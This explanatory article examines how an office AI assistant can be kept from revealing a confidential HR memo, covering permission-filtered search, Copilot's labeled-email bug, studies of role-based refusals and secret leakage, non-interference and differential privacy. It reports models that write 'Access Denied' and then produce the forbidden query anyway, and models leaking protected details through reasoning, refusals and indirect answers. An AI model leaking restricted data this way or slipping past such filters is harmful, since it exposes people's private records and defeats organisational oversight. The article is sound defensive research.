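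Filtering results after the search can still reveal that restricted documents exist. A guard who gets two results where he usually gets five might guess that the other three are restricted. The software can avoid this by fetching more results until it has five permitted ones. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Conductor* that the order of results can also reveal information the asker shouldn't have, if the software ranks documents by their sensitive content before checking authorization.

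Even with filtering before the search, the index contains a copy of the memo that anyone who can open the index directly can read. The filter also depends on an accurate record of who may read what.

Telling the model to withhold the memo gives much less protection, because the memo's text is already in the model's input. The model may quote the text, or the text may influence an answer about something else.

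### How permission filters go wrong

A filter may remove nothing if it checks the search software's account instead of the guard's, which is the confused deputy problem again. Thornton and colleagues' design prevents this by giving the assistant exactly the asker's permissions and no login of its own.

That rule doesn't help when the facilities manager asks, because she can open the investigations folder to run backups. Thornton and colleagues partly address this by making a role count only in the context that grants it. In their example, a doctor doing administrative work can't use a doctor's access. The office could likewise let the manager use her backup role to open the folder during a backup but not during a search.

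The permissions may also be out of date. Search software can copy each file's permissions into the index so that it doesn't have to check every passage with the file server. Suppose it updates the copy at 3 a.m. each night. If the head of HR removes a supervisor's access to the memo at 10 a.m., the file server blocks him immediately, but the search can keep returning passages from the memo to him for another 17 hours. Checking the file server again for the few passages about to go to the model would prevent this, though it would slow the search slightly.

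Current permissions can be far too broad. Microsoft states that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email, shows users only data they already have permission to view. But Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when organizations deploy Copilot. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists typical causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years.

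Staff could already open most of these files before Copilot existed, but finding them took patience. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no figures, and Zenity sells products for policing agents. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If HR once saved the memo in a folder open to all staff, a search for "back door" could find it in seconds, and the filter would correctly let it through.

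Finally, the software may not check a file's confidentiality mark. If its filter checks only permissions, a "Confidential" heading has no effect. Microsoft lets administrators add a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes items with a chosen sensitivity label from Copilot's answers. According to Microsoft, the policy covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and doesn't cover calendar invites, so it wouldn't exclude an invite titled "Disciplinary meeting, badge 17".

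The policy has also depended on where a file is stored. It worked for files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, because Copilot used the file's address there to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension to other locations, including a user's own computer.

A label also protects a file only if someone has applied it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep files and emails out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant if software has already classified them as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft estimated it would be available in January 2027.

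### Copilot and the confidential emails

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails that companies had labeled confidential and had configured it not to use. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, as quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and the fix was still rolling out on 10 February.

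Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The user had written the emails, so the permission filter would not have excluded them. In *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, TechRadar presumed that Copilot could also read the incoming messages in those threads, though the user would normally have had access to those too.

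That defense addresses only one of the two questions a company may care about. The companies had used the label to keep certain text away from the assistant, even when a permitted user was asking, and it did not work in those two folders. The office would have the same problem if it relied on a "Confidential" label to keep the memo out of the facilities manager's searches. She has permission to read the memo, so if the label check failed, nothing else would keep it out of her results.

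Office 365 for IT Pros recommends a second control, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. For the investigations folder, this seems safer than relying on file labels because it doesn't require someone to label each new memo, although it is another setting that has to work.

A label policy that protects a file's content may still reveal that the file exists. The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a test, run after the fix, that used a labeled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny." When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), also from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that a similar policy had left no visible trace of a sensitive document. If the guard asked about an employee by name,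 a reply like Copilot's would reveal that a confidential file mentions her.

### Asking a model to refuse

The remaining place to filter is inside the model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow written access rules when they answer questions about databases. Each database had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few tables and columns. The model saw the question, the database's structure and the rules for the user's role. It had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

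Researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single model decided whether a question was permitted and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of permitted and forbidden questions.

The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's refusals that were correct and R is the share of forbidden questions it refused. A perfect system scores 1. The table gives each design's best result on two collections of questions, Spider and BIRD. BIRD has more complicated databases and longer rules.

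| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides and answers | 0.832 | 0.780 |
| A second model checks the query | 0.883 | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Checking helped on both collections. Fine-tuning did best on Spider but worst on BIRD, probably because the training examples all came from Spider. An office that fine-tuned a model on this year's folders and roles might see a similar drop after a reorganization.

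Longer policies caused more mistakes. On BIRD, the design with a checker scored 0.90 with short policies (about 2,700 characters on average) and 0.69 with long ones (about 22,700). It isn't clear which kind of mistake increased, because Klisura and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile. They report that wrongly permitted requests rose from 5.5% to 33%, but also that the system refused 97.4% of forbidden requests under the long policies.

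Smaller models occasionally wrote "Access Denied" and then produced all or part of the forbidden query anyway. A test harness that checked only for the refusal would have counted these failures as successes.

Klisura and colleagues used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, and current ones would probably do better. But they determined the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns a question needed with those the role could access. Where such a program exists, an office should use it instead of a model. The researchers chose databases because they could score the answers exactly, and they caution that their results may not apply to summaries and reports, where violations are harder to spot.

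#### Training a model to know its users

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, went further and trained models on examples of who may ask what, without giving them written rules. They invented organizations with 20 roles arranged in a tree. Each role could ask its own set of questions and those of every role below it:

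A(r) = the union of S(r′) for all r′ ≤ r,

where S(r′) is the set of questions that belong to role r′, and r′ ≤ r means that r is the same role or inherits its permissions. During training, the model saw the user's role in front of each question, followed by either an answer or a refusal.

On questions adapted from an existing collection, the six models that wrote full answers granted 24% to 34% of the requests they should have refused and refused 17% to 23% of legitimate ones. Models that only decided whether to grant access refused fewer legitimate requests, but even the best of them granted about 18% of the forbidden ones.

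These rates may overstate the problem for a real organization. Almheiri and colleagues used software to group similar questions and assign the groups to roles, so some boundaries may have had little logic for a model to learn. A real boundary, such as "only HR may read investigations", would be easier to learn. But the tree fits the office badly, because senior staff don't automatically get to read the personnel files of everyone below them, and an investigation may concern a manager.

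### A gate that ignores the question

In Privacy Conductor, Thornton and colleagues give the model no part in deciding which documents it can read. The search software first lists candidate documents by reference number only. A gate then checks each document's label against the asker's role and assignments. The software fetches only the permitted documents and puts their text into the model's input.

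The gate doesn't use the text of the question, so rewording a question can't change which documents it lets through. To retrieve a personnel file, someone needs both a permitted role and an assignment to the person the file is about. An HR officer who was not working on the back-door case couldn't retrieve the memo, even though her role lets her read other investigations.

The researchers tested the gate with 105 invented clinic documents and 24 invented users, which gave 2,520 possible requests. It allowed 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that they built the gate correctly, but any correct program would get the same score. They tested only the gate, not the complete search, so they didn't measure whether the ordering of candidates reveals anything.

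The more informative experiment tested whether a model could write the labels. Each model read each document once and assigned it a sensitivity level and a list of roles that may receive it. The models had general guidance about which roles need which records, but not the researchers' labels. The gate then applied each model's labels to the same 2,520 requests.

| Model | Role lists that matched exactly | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests denied | Decisions that changed over five labelings |
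|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, without extended thinking | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Models assigned the correct sensitivity level to 78% to 86% of documents. They were much worse at listing which roles should receive a document, and every forbidden request that got through did so because of a wrong role list. Using a bigger model didn't reliably help, and neither did voting. With Sonnet 5's five labelings combined by majority vote, the gate allowed 66 forbidden requests, more than with any single labeling.

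One person wrote the policy used as the standard, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The last column of the table avoids that problem because it compares each model only with itself. If the office had Opus 4.8 label its documents, access to some of them would depend on the day it ran the software.

Privacy Conductor has other weak points. Labels apply to whole documents, so if a guard copied two sentences of the memo into an incident log, the gate would have to allow or deny the entire log. The gate also controls only what it delivers to the model. If the head of HR discussed the memo with the assistant at noon and the guard continued the same conversation that night, the text would already be in the conversation. The researchers assumed that everyone acts in good faith and left attacks for future work.

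### Should a model ever decide?

Almheiri and colleagues want models to respect roles because ordinary safety training treats every user alike, even though an answer that is fine for a chief executive can be wrong for a researcher. Thornton and colleagues hold that a model should not decide who may see a document, however good it becomes. Their main reason is that the document doesn't show who may see it. The memo describes what a colleague saw at the back door, but whether the employee's supervisor may read it depends on a decision by HR. Even a more capable model can't find that decision by reading the memo if HR hasn't written it down.

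This is a convincing objection to letting a model invent the access list. It is weaker against the designs that Klisura and colleagues tested, in which a person had already written the rules and the model only had to apply them. Those models applied the rules unreliably, and better models may make fewer errors. But if the rules are precise enough to grade a model's answers, ordinary software can usually apply them too, without those errors.

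A model's judgement is still useful within the limits a gate sets, for example to decide whether a log entry is relevant to an alarm. Researchers on both sides allow for combining the methods. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data calls for both training and external checks. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive parts of a label while an accountable person approves the list of roles, though they haven't tested this. Having a model draft labels may be the only practical way to start on a server with thousands of unlabeled files.

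### Documents learned in training

Search filters can't help if the model learned the memo in training. Suppose the office fine-tunes the assistant's model on everything on the server to teach it about the building. Training makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The memo's influence is spread across weights the model also uses for everything else, so there is no separate file inside the model to restrict.

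If the guard then asks about the back door, the model may answer from its weights without searching, so the gate receives no request to deny. Deleting the memo from the server wouldn't change the weights. A model doesn't memorize everything it trains on, but it can leak what it has memorized, and the office has no list of what that includes. The role training that Almheiri and colleagues studied could make the model refuse some of these questions, but models trained this way still make errors.

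Some researchers have instead tried giving each access group its own part of the model. They usually build these parts with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a table of weights W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter adds about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8%, so storing one for each group takes little space.

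Klisura and colleagues describe two such systems. PermLLM trains adapters on separate domains of data, each containing records that require the same credentials. AdapterSwap links adapters to access levels and, when the model runs, combines the ones the user is entitled to. In the office, an adapter trained on the investigations folder would load only for HR. The guard would get a model that had not been trained on the memo, unless someone had put a copy in another group's training data. Software outside the model would choose the adapter, so the gate could again withhold restricted material, this time by not loading the HR adapter for the guard.

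Klisura and colleagues write that these systems often assume clear boundaries between domains and require someone to maintain several adapters. They add that PermLLM separates broad areas such as finance and healthcare, but not the roles within each. An adapter for all personnel investigations would have the same weakness, because it could expose every case to an HR officer assigned to only one. Klisura and colleagues criticize the designs but did not measure how often either system leaks.

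A separate adapter for each case would control access more precisely, but the office would have to train one whenever a case opened and retrain it whenever someone removed a document. For an office of 40 people, it would be simpler to leave the investigations folder out of training and let HR reach it through a search that checks permissions.

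## What can a system reveal that it cannot display?

A search filter doesn't help once the memo has reached the model. Suppose someone saved a copy with the floor plans and a search for "back door" returned it. The office's output filter blocks any reply that repeats eight or more words in a row from the investigations folder, but the assistant can still reveal much of what the memo says.

### What gets past an output filter

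A summary in different words passes the filter, and so does a French translation, because it shares almost no wording with the English original. The office could instead have a second model look for the memo's meaning, which would probably catch many summaries and translations. One-word answers are harder to catch. If the guard asks whether the memo is about someone on the second floor and the assistant says "no", the guard can rule out everyone on that floor, even though the reply contains nothing for the filter or the second model to recognize.

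A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so ten answers can distinguish up to 2^10 = 1,024. In this office of 40 staff, six truthful answers are enough to single out the employee, since 2^6 = 64.

A refusal can also reveal information, as Copilot's reply about the fictitious Project Bunny did. If the assistant replies "no such file" when a file doesn't exist and "you may not see that file" when it does, the guard learns whether the file exists. The office can use one reply for both cases, such as "I found nothing you have access to", which is true either way. Both replies also have to take the same time, because a guard may notice that the assistant is slower when it finds a file and has to check the permissions.

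### How often models reveal what they were told to keep

Leading models rarely reveal a secret to someone who simply asks for it. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, gave models a short confidential text and told them to share it only with users who supplied a password. Across 500 scenarios, seven closed models from OpenAI and Google revealed the text to 0% to 0.2% of users without the password. But the researchers counted only exact copies as leaks, so a model that paraphrased the text or hinted at it would have passed.

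Agents reveal sensitive information while doing ordinary work, even when nobody is trying to extract it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent gathers material from sources such as email and meeting notes and writes to a particular recipient. By default, the material included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. The nine models tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, with GPT-5 at 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53% of the items the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the needed items generally disclosed more of the sensitive ones too, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). None of these models is current. Another model judged the disclosures and agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time.

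One-word answers and refusals also leaked information in practice. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received three invented personal records and an instruction to disclose each record only to the person it concerned. No gate or filter outside the model enforced this rule. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model, disclosed another person's details in response to 4% of direct requests and 95% of one type of indirect request. It also correctly answered 93% of yes-or-no questions about another person's diagnosis, compared with about half expected from guessing.

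Gemma 4 31B did much better, disclosing no details in either of those request tests. Its answers about diagnoses were no better than chance because it nearly always said "no". But in 96% of cases, it correctly told users whether another person was born before them. A filter that looks for names and numbers would miss these answers.

Another model, Qwen3 32B, revealed information through its refusals. With reasoning switched on, it refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. For most of the people without a diagnosis, it answered "no". If half the people in the records had such a diagnosis, a refusal would mean a 75% chance that the person in question had one.

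#### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users or keep it in a log. An office that filters only the final answer may miss a leak in the reasoning. In the four model families that could reason first, Otroshi Shahreza found protected details in the reasoning but not the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. For Qwen3 8B, switching on reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies had a leak in the reasoning, the answer or both.

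Telling models to keep private details out of their reasoning has worked poorly. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to write placeholders instead of these details while reasoning still wrote at least one real detail 19% to 78% of the time. Otroshi Shahreza added a similar instruction and saw no significant drop in leaks that appeared only in the reasoning.

A model can also repeat a secret from its earlier reasoning after the original record has been removed. In one of his tests, the software removed a person's record after the first reply but left the model's reasoning in the conversation. That reasoning contained a leak in 57 of Olmo 3 7B's conversations, and in 8 of those the model repeated part of the record in its second reply. The office should therefore apply its filter to the reasoning as well, or have the harness discard the reasoning after each reply.

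#### Secrets that affect unrelated text

A secret can affect a model's reply on an unrelated subject. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but one model given "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument. A second model was then shown a word and two stories, and had to pick the story whose writer had been given that word. It was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

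The reader did slightly worse than chance on stories by GPT-5.4 (42%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), which means these stories also depended on the word. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, most of them avoided it so thoroughly that the reader usually picked the wrong story. For GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would have given the right answer 91.2% of the time.

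In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found similar avoidance with secret numbers. Eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained a small model to guess the number from replies to ordinary, unrelated requests. In the best cases, it recovered two-digit secrets every time from two models, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6.

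The models that most consistently avoided the protected value when producing other numbers leaked the most. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more under a detailed confidentiality policy than under a one-line instruction. The guesser got 64% of digits right under the policy and about 5% under the instruction, compared with 10% expected by chance.

The guesser has to know how long the secret is and needs many sample replies from the same model. Even then, two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits. Nobody in an office of 40 is likely to train such a guesser. A more realistic worry is that a manager asks about a weekend badge, hears that the assistant would hold off for now, and could infer restricted information from that reply.

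### Non-interference

In all these cases, a different secret would have led to a different reply, or at least made some replies more likely. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, built a definition of secrecy on this idea. One group of users is non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands w, delete the first group's commands from it, and compare what a user u in the second group sees:

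view_u(w) = view_u(w without the first group's commands).

If HR's commands to create, change and delete a file are non-interfering with the guard, and the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always report to the guard that the file doesn't exist, whatever HR has done since.

For the assistant, it is more convenient to change the secret itself. Let x be everything the guard may influence or know, such as his question and the door events, and let s be the content of the investigations folder. The assistant satisfies non-interference if

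view(x, s) = view(x, s′)

for every x and every pair s and s′. With the permitted inputs fixed, changing the secret must not change what the observer sees. A model's replies vary by chance, so in practice each reply must be equally likely under s and s′. The view also includes the reply's length, its timing and any visible reasoning.

Holtzman and West found a case that nearly meets this standard. When they asked for short jokes instead of stories, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a reader could not match words to jokes. Giving the same reply every time would reveal nothing about the secret word, but the reply would not be very useful.

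### Why a filter cannot check for it

Imagine two versions of the assistant, each of which the manager asks about a weekend badge for the employee.

| | If the memo exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | "Please ask HR." | "Please ask HR." |
| Version B | "Please ask HR." | "Yes, go ahead." |

Because the memo exists, both versions give the same three-word reply. That reply reveals nothing when it comes from version A, but reveals that something is wrong when it comes from version B. A filter that sees only those words has to treat the two versions alike, because they differ in what they would have replied if the memo did not exist.

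In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what any such check can enforce. He considered mechanisms, such as gates and firewalls, that watch a program run step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. He noted that replacing a forbidden step with a harmless one makes no real difference, so a filter that swaps a bad reply for a stock message also counts.

A mechanism of this kind can only enforce a rule that can be checked one run at a time, without knowing what will happen later or what would have happened in another run. Any violation must also occur at an identifiable moment in the run. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. "The guard's account never opens the memo" is a safety property because a single request would violate it. This doesn't hold for "The guard learns nothing about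 the memo", since what he learns depends on what he would have seen if the memo had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave rules of this second sort a general form. They call a record of one run a trace and treat a system as the set of all its possible traces. An ordinary rule divides traces into good and bad, and a system obeys it if all its traces are good. A hyperproperty divides whole sets of traces, so it can require that any two runs with the same permitted inputs look the same to the guard. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that no rule about single traces could express. (The same is true of some rules that have nothing to do with secrecy, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs.)

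A filter can therefore reveal what it is meant to hide. Removing some of a system's possible behaviors never breaks a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose the office sets its filter to delete the employee's name from every reply. When someone asks for the staff list, the reply contains 39 names instead of 40. The full list would have revealed nothing about the investigation, but now the reader can tell from the missing name whom it concerns.

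A run-time check can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than the office needs. Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The check needs only two states, "has read" and "has not read". In the office, the harness could stop all replies to the guard once anything from the investigations folder reaches the model. That would block many harmless replies, and the guard might infer from the sudden silence that his question had turned up something restricted. It is safer to bar the model from opening the folder while it works for the guard, and a gate can enforce this as an ordinary access rule.

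The theory also does not rule out checks that use more than one run. Testers can compare runs with different secrets, and software can track labels on data inside the agent.

### Ways out besides the reply

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can let someone else's program work on private data without the program passing any of it to the program's owner. He pointed out that a customer can usually tell from the results when a program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

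The office has the same problem if the head of HR asks the assistant to help draft her final report. She is the customer, and the facilities manager, who runs the assistant, is the owner. The manager could learn the memo's content in several ways even if the assistant never messages her.

Some leaks involve storage. The assistant may remember the conversation and use it when the manager next asks a question, or it may leave a temporary file in a folder she can open. Other leaks use information that she has to receive anyway, such as the bill in Lampson's example. An itemized bill for the assistant might show that HR ran a long job the day after the back-door incident. Lampson also described covert channels, which are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how much a program slows down the rest of the computer.

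Lampson's simplest solution was to isolate the confined program completely, so that it has no memory between uses and calls no other program, but he considered this impractical. A more workable rule lets it call other programs if each is trusted or also confined. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed that the customer decide in advance what the owner will observe. For example, HR might pay a flat fee, and the computer might run every job at the same speed, adding pointless work where necessary.

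This can take a lot of resources, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. As a less demanding alternative, he proposed accepting some leakage through covert channels and limiting how much they can carry. The office could apply the same idea to replies. If the assistant may send the guard only one of four fixed messages, such as "no action needed" or "check the back door", each message carries at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. One such message a night for thirty nights could still carry 60 bits, although an assistant that isn't trying to leak information would presumably reveal far less.

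### Learning about a file that nobody opened

Even if the gate keeps the memo from the model, door events can reveal the investigation, as the three Friday meetings did. Non-interference with the folder doesn't prevent this, because the door events are permitted inputs. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside the problem of people inferring secrets from information they are allowed to have.

Suppose the office lets all staff ask the assistant how many people have used a room, but not who they were. HR is holding its interviews in one room. An employee asks how many staff entered it this week, and the assistant answers 7. He then asks for the number excluding the facilities team, and the assistant answers 6. The facilities manager is the only member of that team, so he can tell that she entered the room.

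Neither answer names anyone or identifies her by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about salary totals, from 1975, raised the same difficulty.

Many organizations refuse to publish counts for very small groups. A minimum of 5 doesn't help here, because 7 and 6 are both above it. A minimum of 10 would block these two answers, but the same subtraction would work on counts of 31 and 30 for the front door.

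The office could instead refuse any question whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. The software would then have to keep a record of everyone's questions, since two colleagues can ask one each and compare the answers. It would also have to decide whether to refuse by comparing who is in each group, without using the counts. If it refused only when the two counts differed by exactly 1, the refusal would reveal the answer it was meant to hide. Checking pairs of questions also isn't enough, because people can combine three or more counts.

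### Adding noise

Another approach is to make every count slightly wrong. Before the assistant receives a count, software adds a random number z drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b).

Small errors are the most likely, and positive and negative errors are equally likely. The scale b sets the typical size of an error. The standard deviation is b√2, or about 2.8 when b is 2.

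The employee might now get answers of 9 and 4, or 5 and 8. Each answer has its own noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4. With that much noise, he can learn little about whether the true difference is 1 or 0.

Differential privacy is a definition that makes this protection exact. Let D and D′ be two sets of door records that are identical except that one of them leaves out one person's records. A procedure M that produces answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers S,

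Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any answer can be with a person's records than without them, and ε (epsilon) sets that limit. At ε = 0, the records have no effect on the answers. This is non-interference, and it makes the counts useless. A larger ε allows more accurate answers but also more leakage.

One person changes a headcount by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale b gives each count ε = 1/b, or 0.5 for a scale of 2. The manager affects only the first of the two counts, because the second leaves her team out. Any pair of answers is therefore at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if she was in the room as if she wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she had been there could end up at no more than about 62%, even if he knew exactly who else was in the room. Without noise, he could combine that knowledge with the counts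 to work out for certain whether she was there.

#### What it costs

With a noise scale of 2, about 22% of answers (e^(−1.5)) are off by more than 3. A true count of 7 could easily come back as 3 or 11. An error of 3 would hardly matter in a company counting 700 people, but it matters a great deal in an office of 40. It would be unacceptable during a fire, so the fire service should get an exact list under a separate permission.

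Noise also limits how many questions the software can answer. If it drew new noise each time, an employee could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would shrink the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28 and make 7 easy to tell from 6. The software can prevent this by storing its answer and repeating it, but that doesn't protect against the many slightly different questions an employee could ask about overlapping groups.

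The usual solution is a privacy budget. When one person's records affect several answers, the values of ε add up, so the office sets a total and the software stops answering when that total is reached. With a total of 1 split equally among k questions, each answer needs noise of scale k.

| Questions allowed | Scale of noise in each count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
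| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 40 | 40 | 57 |

The counts are nearly useless in this office at ten questions. Everyone who might share answers also has to share one budget, so one curious employee can use it up for the rest.

Starting a new budget every week would keep the service running but weaken the protection for anyone who returns. If the manager attends interviews three weeks in a row and an employee asks for one count each week, the limit rises from 1.65 to e^1.5, or about 4.5. The employee's 50% guess could then rise to 82%.

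The software that adds the noise and tracks the budget has to sit between the door system and the assistant that answers staff questions. The building assistant reads individual door events for its night work. If it also answers staff questions with those events in its input, only the model's judgement keeps it from sharing the exact counts and the names. The office would do better to answer staff through a separate assistant that receives only the noisy counts.

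Even then, differential privacy protects only one person's contribution. If the interview room is normally empty, a week with seven visitors will usually stand out despite noise of scale 2, and staff may guess that HR is investigating someone. To keep that secret, the office would have to leave the room out of the counts, along with a few ordinary rooms so that the gap doesn't point to it.

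## Can information be held back once the system has read it?

Information can be held back after the system has read it if software outside the model tracks what the restricted text may have influenced. An output filter searches the assistant's words for the memo, so it misses a paraphrase or a one-word answer. Information-flow control does not depend on the wording, because the harness labels each piece of data with who may receive it and applies that label to anything the model makes from the data. A French summary of the memo therefore carries the memo's label, as does a "no" that depends on the memo. The harness checks the label before sending anything, and the model cannot remove it.

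Labels also spread to a lot of harmless text, and much of the research on using them with agents tries to limit that.

### What happens when labels mix

Suppose the office uses three labels:

public ⊑ building staff ⊑ investigations.

The symbol ⊑ means that data may move from the label on its left to the one on its right, but not back. The fire-exit plan is labeled "public", door events "building staff", and the memo "investigations". Each recipient has a clearance, which is the most restrictive label of data they may receive. The night guard and the facilities manager are cleared for "building staff", and the head of HR for "investigations".

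When the assistant makes a new item z from x and y, its label is

L(z) = L(x) ⊔ L(y),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that still covers both inputs. A recipient r may receive z only if L(z) ⊑ C(r), where C(r) is r's clearance.

If the assistant writes a report from 200 door events and one personnel record, the report's label is building staff ⊔ investigations, which equals investigations. The head of HR may read the report, but the guard may not, even though he may read 200 of its 201 sources. Both could read a report based only on the door events.

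Labels can form any lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join, rather than a single line. Dorothy Denning described this model in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who may read an item. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because a reader of the combined text must be allowed to read both parts. If door events are open to the guard and the manager, and the memo only to the head of HR, the intersection is empty and nobody may receive the report. The three-level version avoids this by assuming that anyone cleared for investigations may also see door events, and the office has to decide whether that is true.

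### One restricted passage marks everything after it

Software can often trace which values an ordinary program used to compute a result. For example, it can show that a room's headcount came from the door sensors and not from the memo. This tracing doesn't work for a language model, because any word it writes may depend on anything in its context, the text it has received so far. The cautious rule is therefore to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context.

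At 2:20 a.m., the document search returns three lines of the memo, and the context's label rises to "investigations". The model then tries to send the guard the message "Please check the back door". It needed only the door event to write this, but the harness has no way to verify that, so it blocks the message. It also blocks an entry in the incident log, which building staff can read. Nothing lowers the label again, so for the rest of the night the assistant can report only to the head of HR.

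Researchers call this label creep. If a job takes 20 steps and one restricted passage is equally likely to arrive at any of them, an average of 10.5 steps will carry the restricted label. With two such passages at different steps, the average is 14.

Splitting the job among several agents helps, because an agent that has received nothing restricted doesn't get a restricted label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using invented tasks and no language model. Using more agents reduced the share of tool calls with a restricted label, and giving the restricted tools to the same few agents reduced it further. However, if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Labels still spread when agents communicated only as the task required, and Gregory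 and colleagues concluded that better design alone can't solve the problem.

Costa and colleagues measured how labels and checks affect task completion, using real models on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the tasks in the messaging service Slack. With labels and checks switched on, it completed 37.5% and 20.0%. The completion rate for travel tasks hardly fell, because many of their tools were still allowed.

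Those tests mainly concerned a different kind of label, which records whether an outsider could have written a piece of text. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, and the agent may not make a payment based on it. These labels spread in the same way as secrecy labels, so the results give some idea of how much label creep limits what an agent can do. The results are much weaker evidence about keeping a memo from a guard.

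One remedy is to find out which passages a reply needs. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. If the model still writes "Please check the back door" without the memo in its context, the new message can carry the label of the door events. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests another approach, using labels that measure how much information an output carries about a source.

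The system can also read the restricted text in isolation from its main job. Zhou and colleagues run part of a job separately, where its label can rise without affecting the main job. The result comes back sealed, with its own label. Two systems designed for agents, CaMeL and FIDES, build on much the same idea.

### A planning model that never sees the data

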